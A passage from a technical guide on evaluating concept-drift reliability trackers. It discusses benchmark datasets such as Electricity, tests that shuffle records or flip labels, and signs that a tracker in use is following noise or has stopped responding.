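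Electricity also has too few known changes to measure how well a tracker detects them. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) describes one dated event, on 2 May, when the market opened to trade between regions and three measurements that had been constant began to vary. One switch gives almost no information about the average delay. *AIBL* (2026) still uses the data but gives no recovery times, because the true times of change are unknown. It uses the first 5,000 records to start its memory, the next 5,000 to choose settings and the remaining 35,312 for the test.

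Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle the records of seven real datasets, including Electricity, before adding a change at a known time. Shuffling removes any unknown changes and the advantage of repeating the last label, but it also removes the natural order of events. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that common benchmarks lack the correlations its method needs. In some of its streams, each label is the most common of the last five original labels. The generator in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* can turn such dependence on or off, so the same change can be tested with and without it.

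A designer can test a reliability tracker by taking labels known to be correct and reversing 10% of them in simulated good regimes and 40% in bad ones. The test should run twice with the same regimes, once with the labels in their original order and once with them shuffled. If the tracker does well only in the original order, it may be relying on patterns in the labels instead of tracking the source's reliability.

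### Signs of failure in use

Once the tracker is in use, the true regimes are unknown, but some failures are still visible. For example, trust may keep moving up and down, as Zhang and colleagues observed when they refitted their trust model too often. Real switches can also cause such swings, so the designer should check whether the swings persist when the tracker runs on a shuffled copy of its recent observations, since shuffling keeps the average but removes the regimes.

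For our source at s = 0.01, the verdict of a 19-check window changes about once every 35 steps. On a shuffled copy of the record, it changes about once every 12 or 13 steps, because shuffling keeps the window's average close to the cutoff. If the verdict changes about as often on the original record as on the shuffled copy, the tracker is mostly following noise.

An adaptive window that stays at its minimum length is also a bad sign, because either the source is changing too fast or the method is reacting to noise. With a minimum of 16 checks and an average reliability of 75%, the standard error of the estimate is about 11 percentage points, so large swings are normal. If the window stays at its maximum, the source may be stable or may be switching too fast for the method to detect, so the correlation test described earlier is needed.

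The designer can also compare each of the tracker's verdicts with that of a centred window, once later observations are available. Frequent disagreement just after apparent switches means the tracker is reacting too slowly. If the two keep disagreeing, at least one of them is often wrong.

A tracker that has stopped responding can show the same steady, high trust as one that is following a good source. To check, the designer can reverse a random 37.5% of the source's yes-or-no answers in a copy of the stream. This lowers a reliability of 90% to 60%, and the designer doesn't need to know which answers were right. If trust in the copy doesn't fall within the expected delay, the tracker would probably miss a real fall of the same size. The test covers random errors but not systematic ones.
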